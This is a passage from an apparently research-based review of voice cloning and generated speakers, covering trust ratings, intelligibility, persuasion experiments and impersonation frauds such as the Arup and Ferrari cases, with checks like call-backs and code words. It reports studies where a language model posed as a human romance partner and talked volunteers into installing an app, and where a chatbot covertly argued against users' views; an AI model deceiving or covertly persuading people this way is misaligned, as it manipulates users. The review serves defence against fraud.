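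Bakkouche and colleagues told listeners to give the human recording the highest score, which would exaggerate the gap between human and cloned voices. But when they reduced pitch variation in the human recordings to 30% of its normal range, those recordings scored about the same as the XTTS-v2 clones. A clone might therefore score higher than a flat or hesitant reader but lower than a lively one.

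The choice of cloning system explains less of the difference between the two main studies. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with all three systems, including ElevenLabs, while Bakkouche and colleagues' listeners rated ElevenLabs clones about as natural as genuine speech. However, ElevenLabs released a newer model between the two studies, so better software may explain some of the difference.

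Cleaning the recordings could have shifted the results in either direction. Lavan and colleagues removed background noise, which probably made the genuine voices more pleasant, but they also removed breaths, which are a sign of a real person. Zhou and colleagues left in more of the sound of each speaker's microphone and room, and listeners may have rated the speakers lower because of it. Zhou and colleagues think this is unlikely because they checked the clips by hand, but a clip can pass a quality check and still sound rougher than its clone.

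Sample length could matter too. The test with 37 seconds of speech makes it unlikely that Zhou and colleagues' results depend on very short samples, but it doesn't show what would happen with four minutes of speech.

Zhou and colleagues' listeners heard accented speakers mixed with more fluent clones of the same people, and the contrast may also have made the speakers seem worse. The surrounding faces may likewise have influenced judgments in Nightingale and Farid's experiment.

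In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) found that strangers tended to rate clones higher than recordings on traits including trustworthiness, although people who knew the speakers did not. They suggest that listeners prefer the more standard accents and styles that cloning produces. Zhou and colleagues' data could be used to test this idea, because their speakers rated the strength of their own accents from 0 to 10. If clones are more appealing because their accents are more standard, cloning should raise ratings most for the speakers with the strongest accents.

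### Clones are easier to understand in noise

A more regular voice may also be easier to follow. Patti Adank, of University College London, and Han Wang, of the University of Roehampton, expected clones to be harder to understand than people but found the reverse. They used ElevenLabs to clone ten speakers from different regions of England, with nearly six minutes of speech from each (Dolan, 2026, *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments*). Eighty listeners then typed out 80 sentences, half in real voices and half in cloned ones, heard over steady background noise. The noise ranged from 3 decibels quieter than the voice to 6 decibels louder.

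Listeners correctly identified 67.5% of the words spoken by a clone and 54.1% of those spoken by the genuine speaker, a gap of 13.4 percentage points. The researchers' earlier preprint, *Cloned voices are easier to understand in noise than their human originals*, put the advantage at up to 20%, a figure that still appears in Neuroscience News' *AI Voices Outperform Human Speech in Noisy Environments*. According to a press release from AIP Publishing, clones were also easier to understand when the researchers filtered the sound to imitate a cochlear implant. Neuroscience News reports the same advantage for older listeners and for Americans.

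Adank and Wang then used 47 acoustic measurements to look for the reason. The clones had less of the tiny, involuntary wobble in pitch and loudness found in natural voices. They sounded smoother and more regular, which may make a voice easier to separate from noise. How well listeners understood the clones was linked mostly to pitch and harmonics (the layered frequencies that give a voice its texture). For genuine speakers, it was linked more to formants, the resonances created by the shape of the mouth and throat. These are correlations, and Adank now plans to recreate the effect with an open-source system to find its cause.

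Listeners rated the clones' accents as slightly stronger than the speakers' own, whereas Zhou and colleagues found the opposite with non-native speakers. A more standard accent therefore can't be why these clones were clearer.

Cloning may make heavily accented speakers easier to understand but also make them sound less like themselves. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, used ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with a heavy regional accent. They analysed ratings from 67 native Mandarin speakers, leaving out anyone from the same dialect region as the accented speakers. Listeners found the clones easier to understand than the originals, with a larger improvement for the accented speakers. They also judged the accented speakers' clones to be less similar to the originals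 than the standard speakers' clones were, although this difference wasn't reliable for ElevenLabs.

Yang and colleagues found that five speaker-recognition programs did not detect this loss of likeness. After adjusting for how much each person's genuine recordings varied, they found that the programs placed clones of accented speakers no farther from their originals than clones of standard speakers. A company that checks its clones only with such software could therefore miss a change that customers notice immediately.

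### Whether ease of listening explains the trust

People may trust clones more because clones are easier to understand. The psychologists Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar argued in 2010 that listeners find foreign-accented speakers less believable partly because their speech takes more effort to understand. Yang and colleagues found that cloning makes accented speech easier to understand, and Zhou and colleagues found that people trust clones of accented speakers more. But neither study measured both understanding and trust, so the link between their findings is a guess.

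Lavan and colleagues' results are evidence against ease of understanding as a general explanation. They made their clones with software from the company that Adank and Wang used, and from a similar amount of speech, so their clones were probably clear as well. But the clones scored less than two points higher than the genuine speakers for trustworthiness on a 100-point scale. One possible reason is that listeners heard cleaned recordings without added noise, in which even the genuine speakers would have been easy to understand, whereas clarity might matter more on a bad phone line.

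The difference between strangers and acquaintances is harder to explain by clarity. Rosi and colleagues played the same clones to both groups, and a clone that is easier to understand should be easier for everyone. Acquaintances presumably need less help understanding a voice they know, which could shrink the benefit of a clearer clone but wouldn't explain why they sometimes rated the clone as less trustworthy than the recording. Those lower ratings look more like a reaction to a poor likeness.

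Zhou and colleagues' ratings also suggest that clarity is not the only factor in trust. The clones sounded warmer and more like customer service, and a polished, friendly delivery could raise trust even if every word of the original was clear.

Researchers could separate these explanations by adding noise to the clones until listeners understood them only as well as the genuine speakers, then asking for trustworthiness ratings. If the clones' advantage disappeared, ease of listening would be the likely cause. For now, ease of listening plausibly explains part of the advantage for speakers with strong accents, but it is a weak explanation for fluent native speakers.

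## Whether more trusted generated speakers persuade more

Listeners in Zhou and colleagues' study said they would be more willing to trust instructions from a voice clone than from the speaker it copied, and more comfortable confiding in the clone. But these were questionnaire answers, and listeners did not have to act on them. Fewer researchers have measured what people go on to believe, reveal or pay, and many of the strongest experiments used only text, with no face or voice.

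Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) measured both trust and conduct in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, their study of romance scams. They told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people for seven days, but one of the two was a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The researchers allowed only typed messages, with no voice or video. Afterwards the volunteers filled in standard questionnaires about how much they trusted and felt connected to each partner.

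The volunteers trusted the model more than their human partners overall (p = 0.007, so chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and too weak to rule out chance for reliability (p = 0.076). On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

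A gap of six people is weak evidence. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if the four people who complied with the human partner also complied with the model, but about 18% of the time if nobody complied with both. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred one of them. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who may have been less persuasive than experienced fraudsters.

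Higher trust and higher compliance went together, though one may not have caused the other. The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, and spending more time in conversation could have raised both. They described the model as attentive and a good listener. The model had no voice, so their trust came from what it wrote.

### What the words do

Larger experiments have tested persuasion through text alone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world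 champions, and the best could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved participants' ratings than a neutral chat did.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
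| AI limited to the debaters' message length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

The fourth experiment measured real donations. After chatting with an AI system or with one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

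When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

The AI with limits is the most informative row in the table on hyperrealism. The unrestricted AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like, yet it persuaded them 4.2 points less, so any gain from seeming more human was smaller than the loss from saying less. Because the limits changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show that seeming human has no persuasive value.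 But it does show that people can find a speaker more human and be less persuaded by it.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and 12 with them. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This correlation is based on only 13 averages, and the researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well (75%), so people seem to have responded to the number of claims, whether or not they were true.

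*Just the Facts* (2026) tested the role of information more directly, in an experiment where an AI system tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories under different instructions. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and neither did framing the exchange as a debate. Average belief still fell by about 9 and 12 points, respectively. The effect shrank sharply only when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

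*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that typed conversations with two of OpenAI's models changed opinions 41% and 52% more than a single written message from the same model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

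Hyperrealism can't explain the results from typed conversations, because they involved no face or voice. Trust may matter more when the aim is to make people act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as showing that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to take political action. The AI that raised donations also relied on facts, but on narrower ones, about what a given sum would achieve for the charity.

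### Persuasion that people don't notice

Much of the worry about trusted generated speakers is that they could influence people who have their guard down. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a version of this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

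Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. The shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The difference is probably because the policy seldom came up in everyday use, whereas the open conversation was entirely about it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

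The groups differed in what the chatbot argued and how openly, so the experiment doesn't test whether a trusted voice would have made the covert version more persuasive. Even a more trusted voice would have had few chances to persuade people if the subject rarely came up.

### What a voice or a face adds

To measure how much a face or voice adds to persuasion, researchers need to keep the message the same and change only how it reaches people. This is difficult in live conversation because a model words its replies differently each time. Researchers usually approximate this control by giving every version the same instructions and facts.

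Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) ran an experiment with 576 Americans in *Whale You Go Green?*. Some talked aloud to one of four animated characters with generated voices: a beluga whale, likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. Others typed to a text chatbot with the same facts about packaging, and a control group had no conversation. Before and after, everyone made a hypothetical choice of one product from each of four pairs of everyday products. The two products in each pair had the same price, but one had less packaging.

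People who had talked to a character chose between 0.40 and 0.61 more low-packaging products out of four than the control group. People who had used the text chatbot chose no more than the control group. The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the chatbot, because neither had a special identity. People who had talked to the woman chose 0.40 more low-packaging products than those who had used the chatbot.

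This is good evidence that a talking character can add something to the same facts, but it can't be evidence for hyperrealism. The researchers deliberately gave the characters, one of which was a whale, an animated look, and they told participants that the two public figures were simulations. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the face, the voice, and the participant's own experience of speaking aloud.

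The characters had no detectable effect on the share of a bonus that people pledged to a climate cause, or on their willingness to share climate information. The text chatbot's failure seems odd given that Hackenburg and colleagues' AI did persuade people. But the chatbot used short turns and mostly gave figures only when asked, so it may not have made the many claims that seem to make written AI persuasive.

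Other studies have found less difference between channels. *Future You* (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a generated version of their older selves by text, voice or moving avatar. The aim was to make people feel closer to their future selves, and according to Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, the three versions had similar main effects. They also cite an experiment in which giving an agent a body made it seem more present but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week trial that compared text with two voice modes and found no significant difference in loneliness or in how much people socialised.

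Hackenburg and colleagues cite similar results for political messages, in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. Together, these experiments suggest that adding a face or a voice usually has little effect on persuasion. The clearest exception is the shopping result, which involved choices with no consequences.

### Changing the voice and keeping the argument

If some voices persuade better because people trust them more, changing the voice should change how much people are persuaded. In 2025, Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and colleagues compared generated voices, half male-sounding and half female-sounding, in phone calls to about 4,300 American adults (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*). Each call argued against the participant's view on government spending, either on defence or on aid to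 the poor, and all the voices had the same instructions.

*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, describes an experiment that used 14 voices with various accents in calls lasting two to three minutes. Participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI. On average they moved towards the caller's position, and further on defence than on aid to the poor. It made no overall difference whether the caller sounded like a man or a woman.

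The research team's summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, adds that female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes. This effect was small, came from an exploratory analysis, and needs further testing.

In Nightingale and Farid's experiment, a face's gender affected its trustworthiness rating more than whether it was generated. If the same is true of voices, then gender, which had no overall effect on persuasion here, shifts trust ratings more than hyperrealism does. The comparison is loose, since faces and voices may differ and participants had already agreed to take a call from an AI.

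How much a generated voice persuades people can depend heavily on the position it argues for. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people held spoken conversations with an AI system that argued for one of two opposite positions or for neither. Compared with a control group, listeners moved 0.96 points towards one position and 0.38 towards the other.

### Generated speakers against genuine ones

Few experiments compare how persuasive generated and real voices are. OpenAI tested this before releasing GPT-4o, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model's voice was no more persuasive than a person's, either in recorded clips or in live conversation. Conversations with the model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person, and a week later the effect of the AI conversations had fallen to 0.8%. The model and the people chose their own words in the live conversations,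 so the gap may reflect the model's arguments more than its voice. The test also predates the experiments in which written AI beat champion debaters.

Grow Progress' *Can AI Voices Persuade Voters?* reports a cleaner but weaker test. The company, which sells message testing to campaigns, worked with the agency Trilogy Interactive on two adverts for the US Democratic Party, apparently in 2023. The versions of each advert differed only in the voiceover, which was a real man's voice, a real woman's voice, a generated male voice or a generated female voice. The company then asked viewers how they would vote and compared their answers with those of people who had seen a non-political advert.

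In a vendor's test of an advert about drug prices, the real woman's voice raised support for Democrats by 9 points and the real man's by 7. The generated man's voice raised it by 9 points and the generated woman's by only 1. The two generated voices differed from each other by 8 points, but the averages for real and generated voices differed by only 3. In the vendor's other test, of an advert about abortion, the effects ranged from −3 to +4 points, and most were too small to distinguish from chance. Two tests with four voices each can't settle the question, but they give no sign that generated voices as a group are more persuasive.

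Tucciarelli and colleagues' advice experiment is still the most direct comparison for faces. People were more persuaded by faces they had judged real, but whether a face was generated made no difference.

People can also be harder to persuade when they believe their conversation partner is human. In experiments that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, people argued less with a partner described as an AI than with one described as human, and were persuaded more, although a language model wrote the replies in both cases. The topics were matters of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, where people have little reason to fear deception.

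### From a trust rating to a changed mind

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn come closest to testing whether a speaker's ratings explain its influence. After the conversation, participants rated their partner's attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise, and the researchers estimated how much of each character's advantage over the chatbot could have come through those ratings. The ratings could explain about a quarter of the whale's advantage in product choices, but the researchers found no reliable link for the other three characters. The Greta Thunberg character had the largest effect on choices, 0.60 products, of which the ratings accounted for only 0.005.

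Even the result for the whale is uncertain, because people gave their ratings after choosing a soap. Those who had just chosen the greener one may have thought better of the whale that recommended it.

The evidence that looking trustworthy leads people to send money is stronger for real faces. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiment, players sent money more often to versions of real faces altered to look trustworthy. Knight and colleagues' cheerful voice and the attractive generated faces in the hiring experiment were rated higher, but this brought no reliable gain.

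None of these experiments had genuine speakers and generated speakers with known trustworthiness ratings deliver the same script, then measured what listeners did. It is therefore still an assumption that hyperrealistic faces and voices are more persuasive *because* people trust them more. Scaled from Knight and colleagues' results, the trust advantage of generated faces would be worth about 1.4% of a player's stake, while the AI's written case for Save the Children was worth 21% of the bonus. The two tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but on current evidence most of AI's persuasive power comes from what it writes.

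A trusted face or voice may matter more before any argument starts. Peng and colleagues' participants favoured the more trustworthy-looking partner when they had to choose between two, and someone deciding which stranger to answer makes a similar choice. The persuasion experiments don't test this stage, because their participants had already agreed to take part. Gressel and colleagues asked their volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, and they note that many people would drop out at the beginning of a real approach. A profile picture could therefore increase replies even if it had no effect on persuasion.

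## Impersonation of known people, and the checks that stop it

An impersonator has to pass for a particular person the victim already trusts, such as a grandson or a chief financial officer. The voice doesn't need to seem trustworthy to strangers. It can sound pleasant, or even real, without matching that person, and making it more pleasant can make the match worse. Zhou and colleagues' clones sounded warmer and more like native speakers than the people they copied, but a mother would probably notice if her son called without his accent.

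### How often a clone passes for the speaker

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested separately whether voice clones sounded like the person and whether they sounded real. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American volunteers, who had recorded themselves reading sentences and answering questions. To test likeness, they played pairs of clips with different words to 304 listeners, who had not been told that some voices were generated, and asked whether the same person was speaking. Another 300 listeners, who knew about the clones, heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or generated.

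The table shows how often the typical (median) listener in the first group answered "same person".

| Pair of clips | "Same person" |
|---|---|
| Two genuine clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A genuine clip and a clone of the same speaker | 83.3% |
| Genuine clips of two speakers with similar voices | 11.1% |
| A genuine clip and a clone of someone else | 3.6% |

If a similar-sounding stranger scores 11.1% and the speaker scores 100%, the clones' score was about 80% of the way from the stranger's to the speaker's. By Tang and Groh's figures, clones of different speakers, made with a different company's software, were about three quarters of the way.

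The second group correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the genuine voices. They took about 39% of the clones for real people, compared with 67% of the genuine voices, so there was no hyperrealism. These averages give a d′ of about 0.7, well above the 0.10 that Lavan and colleagues found. One reason may be that Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and noises from their recordings. In Barrington and colleagues' study, six clips were judged correctly by everyone who heard them, and all six were genuine recordings with background noise, mouth clicks and "ums".

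The clones passed the test of likeness more easily than the test of sounding human. A phone call is more like the likeness test, because someone who picks up usually wonders who is calling, not whether the caller is a machine. But the listeners had never heard these speakers before and could compare two clips back to back, whereas a relative compares a caller with a voice remembered over years.

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) concludes that a matching voice in forensic evidence doesn't prove who spoke. It also cites a meta-analysis that put people's accuracy at detecting generated audio at 62%, though from only eight estimates. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises a large game-based study in which people with IT experience did no better at detection than others, and older players did worse than younger ones.

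Listeners judged realness more accurately when clips were longer and unscripted. In the preprint of their paper, Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking, for example by asking open-ended questions. The evidence is thin. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% on scripted clips, 77% on unscripted ones and 83% on clips that mixed the two. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity.

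Listeners in the likeness test were also more likely to answer "same person" when the clips were longer. A long conversation might help someone who already suspects a clone but reassure someone who doesn't. The researchers conclude more broadly that people need better detection technology. Farid has a commercial interest in such technology because he co-founded a company that develops it.

### Voices people know

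Lavan and colleagues' listeners didn't know the speakers either, so the researchers caution that clones may be less convincing to people familiar with the voice. In *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (2025), Kanber, Lally and colleagues found that the brain represents the voices of people we know personally in finer detail, which should give a listener more to check a clone against.

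The evidence is mixed on how much familiarity helps. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 200 people who were right about 50% of the time on unfamiliar voices and 80% on familiar ones. In the paper's own experiment, 28 Spanish listeners heard interview clips of Spanish celebrities, half of them cloned, and were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they didn't. Each person heard only 20 clips, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points, but it is unlikely to have missed one of 30. Kramer and colleagues also found that knowing a celebrity's face was little help with generated pictures.

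*Synthetic celebs fabricated family*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes listeners who used their own view of a celebrity, as well as the voice, to decide whether a clip was real. A fraudster who knows what the victim expects to hear could exploit that habit, but an out-of-character request might give the fraud away.

Tests with celebrities are a poor guide to how well people spot fakes of their colleagues and relatives. Students who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time, in a study reviewed in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026). The students could also answer "no idea", so that figure shouldn't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

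*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* found that only strangers tended to prefer clones. People who knew the speaker rated a clone higher the more they thought it resembled their friend. Their trust in the voice seems to depend on likeness, so a clone that is merely pleasant gains less of it.

People don't always trust a character more because it has a familiar voice. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voice of a social-media personality whom their 65 participants followed. Participants often remarked on the likeness, but their trust ratings for the character were no closer to those for the real person than when it had a stranger's voice.

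The researchers measured eight traits and impressions, and only extraversion moved reliably towards the real person. One such result out of eight could easily be due to chance. The character's stiff face put off many participants. They could also see that it wasn't the person they knew, whereas someone phoned by an impersonator can't see the caller.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to a real fraud. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair, and staged a scam call to the other that appeared to come from that person's own number. They found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive. But with only 14 participants and no comparison calls in a stranger's voice, the results don't show how much of the effect came from the clone and how much from the familiar number. Seeing "Mum" on the screen may go a long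 way toward convincing someone before the caller speaks.

### Arup and Ferrari

Fraudsters impersonated executives of two companies in 2024, and only one of the companies lost money. Hong Kong police described the first case to reporters that February without naming the company. In May, the British engineering firm Arup confirmed that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

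According to the police, an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but the doubts went away after a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. The police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage beforehand from existing videos of the real people.

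Both the police and the company have confirmed the loss and the use of generated colleagues. But the details of the meeting, and of why it was convincing, come from one employee's account, relayed by the police. No recording is public, so nobody outside the investigation can judge how good the imitations were.

Later retellings have also simplified the story. *AI Voice Cloning* (2026), a blog post by the security company Trend Micro, describes the employee joining what seemed to be a routine call and leaves out the earlier suspicion.

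Bloomberg reported the second case in July 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition from an unfamiliar number, and the sender claimed to be the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. A caller then phoned, with a good imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation, said he needed to verify the caller's identity, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up.

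Almost every detail of this story comes from Bloomberg's sources, and Ferrari declined to comment at the time. The public evidence also doesn't rule out a human mimic. The story is plausible, but it is much weaker evidence than the Arup case, even though the two often appear side by side as if equally well established.

If both accounts are right, both employees were suspicious at first, though the outcomes differed. The Arup employee then relied on the faces and voices, which the fraudsters had prepared, while the Ferrari executive checked for a fact that the caller didn't have.

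### Officials and politicians

In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on a State Department cable about someone who impersonated the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. The impostor set up an account on the messaging app Signal and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails; according to the cable, the impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style.

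The Associated Press also obtained the cable, and the State Department confirmed that it was investigating. An official told the AP that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated". But both news reports rely on the same cable, and neither the voicemails nor any technical analysis of them is public.

On 15 May 2025, weeks before the Rubio impostor set up the account, the FBI warned that people were sending messages while posing as senior US officials. It published another warning on 19 December, reporting in its title that the officials "continue to be impersonated". The warnings evidently didn't stop the attempts, though they may have made the targets more careful.

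The best-documented impersonation dates from January 2024, when tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, the political consultant Steven Kramer commissioned the call, a magician made the audio for $150, and a phone company transmitted it. US regulators fined Kramer $6 million. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, although there was no dispute about who made the call or how. It is unknown how many people the call kept from voting.

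### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime from the public, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It marked 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, as related to AI. The table shows the kinds of fraud in which impersonation is most likely to matter. Business email compromise means tricking a company into sending a payment, often by posing as an executive or a supplier.

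| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence or romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
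| All complaints, including other types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

The confidence category includes "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. The FBI puts losses from these scams at just over $5 million.

The $893 million total covers more than generated faces and voices, because the FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI. That includes chatbots that write romance messages or official-sounding emails, with no face or voice involved. It could also include a swindle that advertised an "AI trading" product. Investment fraud makes up about 70% of the total, and the FBI's description of it includes both automated conversations and generated videos of celebrities, without separating the two.

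The label also misses many cases. Victims who don't realise a voice was cloned have no reason to mention AI, which is more likely with better clones. Other victims don't report the crime. Arup's loss in Hong Kong was nearly as large as the total losses from AI-related business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025, which suggests either that such large losses are rare or that companies often don't report them to the FBI.

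The FBI argues that many victims can't have realised AI was involved, because investment losses as a whole exceeded $8 billion. That total doesn't prove the point, since much of the fraud that victims didn't attribute to AI may not have involved it.

People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-related ones. Fraudsters may use AI less against older people, or older people may notice it less, which would fit their worse results in the game-based study. Their AI-related losses were $352 million, or 39% of all such losses. The FBI didn't label complaints as AI-related in earlier years, so these figures can't show whether the problem is growing.

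Loss figures that cover impersonation with or without AI are less ambiguous. The FBI recorded $798 million in losses to government impersonation in 2025. The US Federal Trade Commission, which collects consumer complaints separately, recorded $2.95 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2024. Most of these frauds probably didn't need a cloned face or voice, and a procedure that stops impersonation in general would prevent them too.

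### Checks that work against a perfect imitation

The most useful checks work even when the voice is flawless. Calling back on a known number is one, because the phone network connects the call to that number and the listener doesn't have to judge the voice. In a December 2024 notice on generative AI fraud, the FBI advises people to hang up, look up the organisation's number and call it. The Federal Trade Commission gives similar advice about calls that seem to come from relatives in trouble.

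The victim has to place the call, using a number from their own records. Sharevski, Loop and colleagues (2025) note in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* that the number displayed on an incoming call is trivial to fake, so it doesn't prove who is calling. Replying to an email doesn't verify the sender either if the fraudster has broken into the mailbox, a common method in business email compromise.

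A fraudster could still defeat a call-back by taking over the real person's phone number. Criminals sometimes do this by tricking the phone company into moving the number to their own device, which is called SIM swapping. The FBI received 971 complaints about it in 2025, compared with more than 32,000 about government impersonation. A more everyday problem is that the real person may not pick up, and the caller will have a reason why the money can't wait.

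The FBI notice also recommends that families agree on a secret word or phrase. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* arrived at the same idea after hearing how well the calls worked. A code word works like a password, and copying a voice doesn't reveal it. But the family has to remember a word that it may not need for years, and someone has to insist on hearing it from what sounds like a crying child. If anyone has typed it into a message, a hacked account could expose it. Code words are also awkward for a company with thousands of employees, because too many people would soon have to know them.

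Companies can require a second person to approve large payments, but how much this helps depends on whether that person checks independently. Suppose a fraudster has a 20% chance of deceiving any one employee. If two employees check separately, the chance of deceiving both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The chance stays at 20% if the second simply trusts the first, and close to 20% if both attended the same video meeting with generated colleagues. A second approver therefore adds much more protection if that person's job includes a call-back.

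The Ferrari executive's method, asking something that only the real person can answer, needs no preparation. The answer must not be public or sit in an email account that the fraudster may have read, which rules out birthdays, schools and most of what people post online. A question about a recent private conversation works better. If the real person forgets the answer, the only consequence is a call-back, whereas a wrong guess by an impostor ends the fraud.

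All four checks work only if someone uses them. If people ask for a code word only when a voice sounds odd, they are still judging the voice, and they will never test the best clones. The Ferrari executive reportedly asked about the book because the caller's intonation and phone number had already made him wary. Requiring a check for every payment above a certain size avoids this problem, but it causes some delay and means a junior employee has to ring the real boss about genuine requests.

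### Advice and evidence

The official advice comes without measurements of how many people follow it or how much fraud it prevents. The FBI's April 2026 release, as printed by the Banner Press, tells people to "Take a Beat" and resist pressure to act quickly. This is sensible because pressure keeps people from calling back, but it is based on experience with fraud cases and has not been tested. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* also did not test whether code words would have stopped its scam calls.

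Sharevski and colleagues tested warnings more directly, with 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people. They compared scam calls that had no warning with calls that began with either a short spoken warning or one that explained the context. According to the paper's title, users really do heed such warnings. Spoken warnings reach people who can't see a notice on a screen, and they come when the listener has to decide. However, a phone company can play one only if it already has reason to suspect a scam, and a single call that appears to come from a relative's number may give it none.

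Advance warnings can also work. In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues warned past victims of telephone fraud about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later, a researcher who had once worked as a telemarketer called them with a mock scam. Participants who had been warned were less likely to accept the offer outright, even if the warning had described a different scam. A warning about the same scam led to more flat refusals, but it had lost some of its effect by four weeks. The callers were strangers selling something, so the result may not apply to a call that imitates a daughter's voice.

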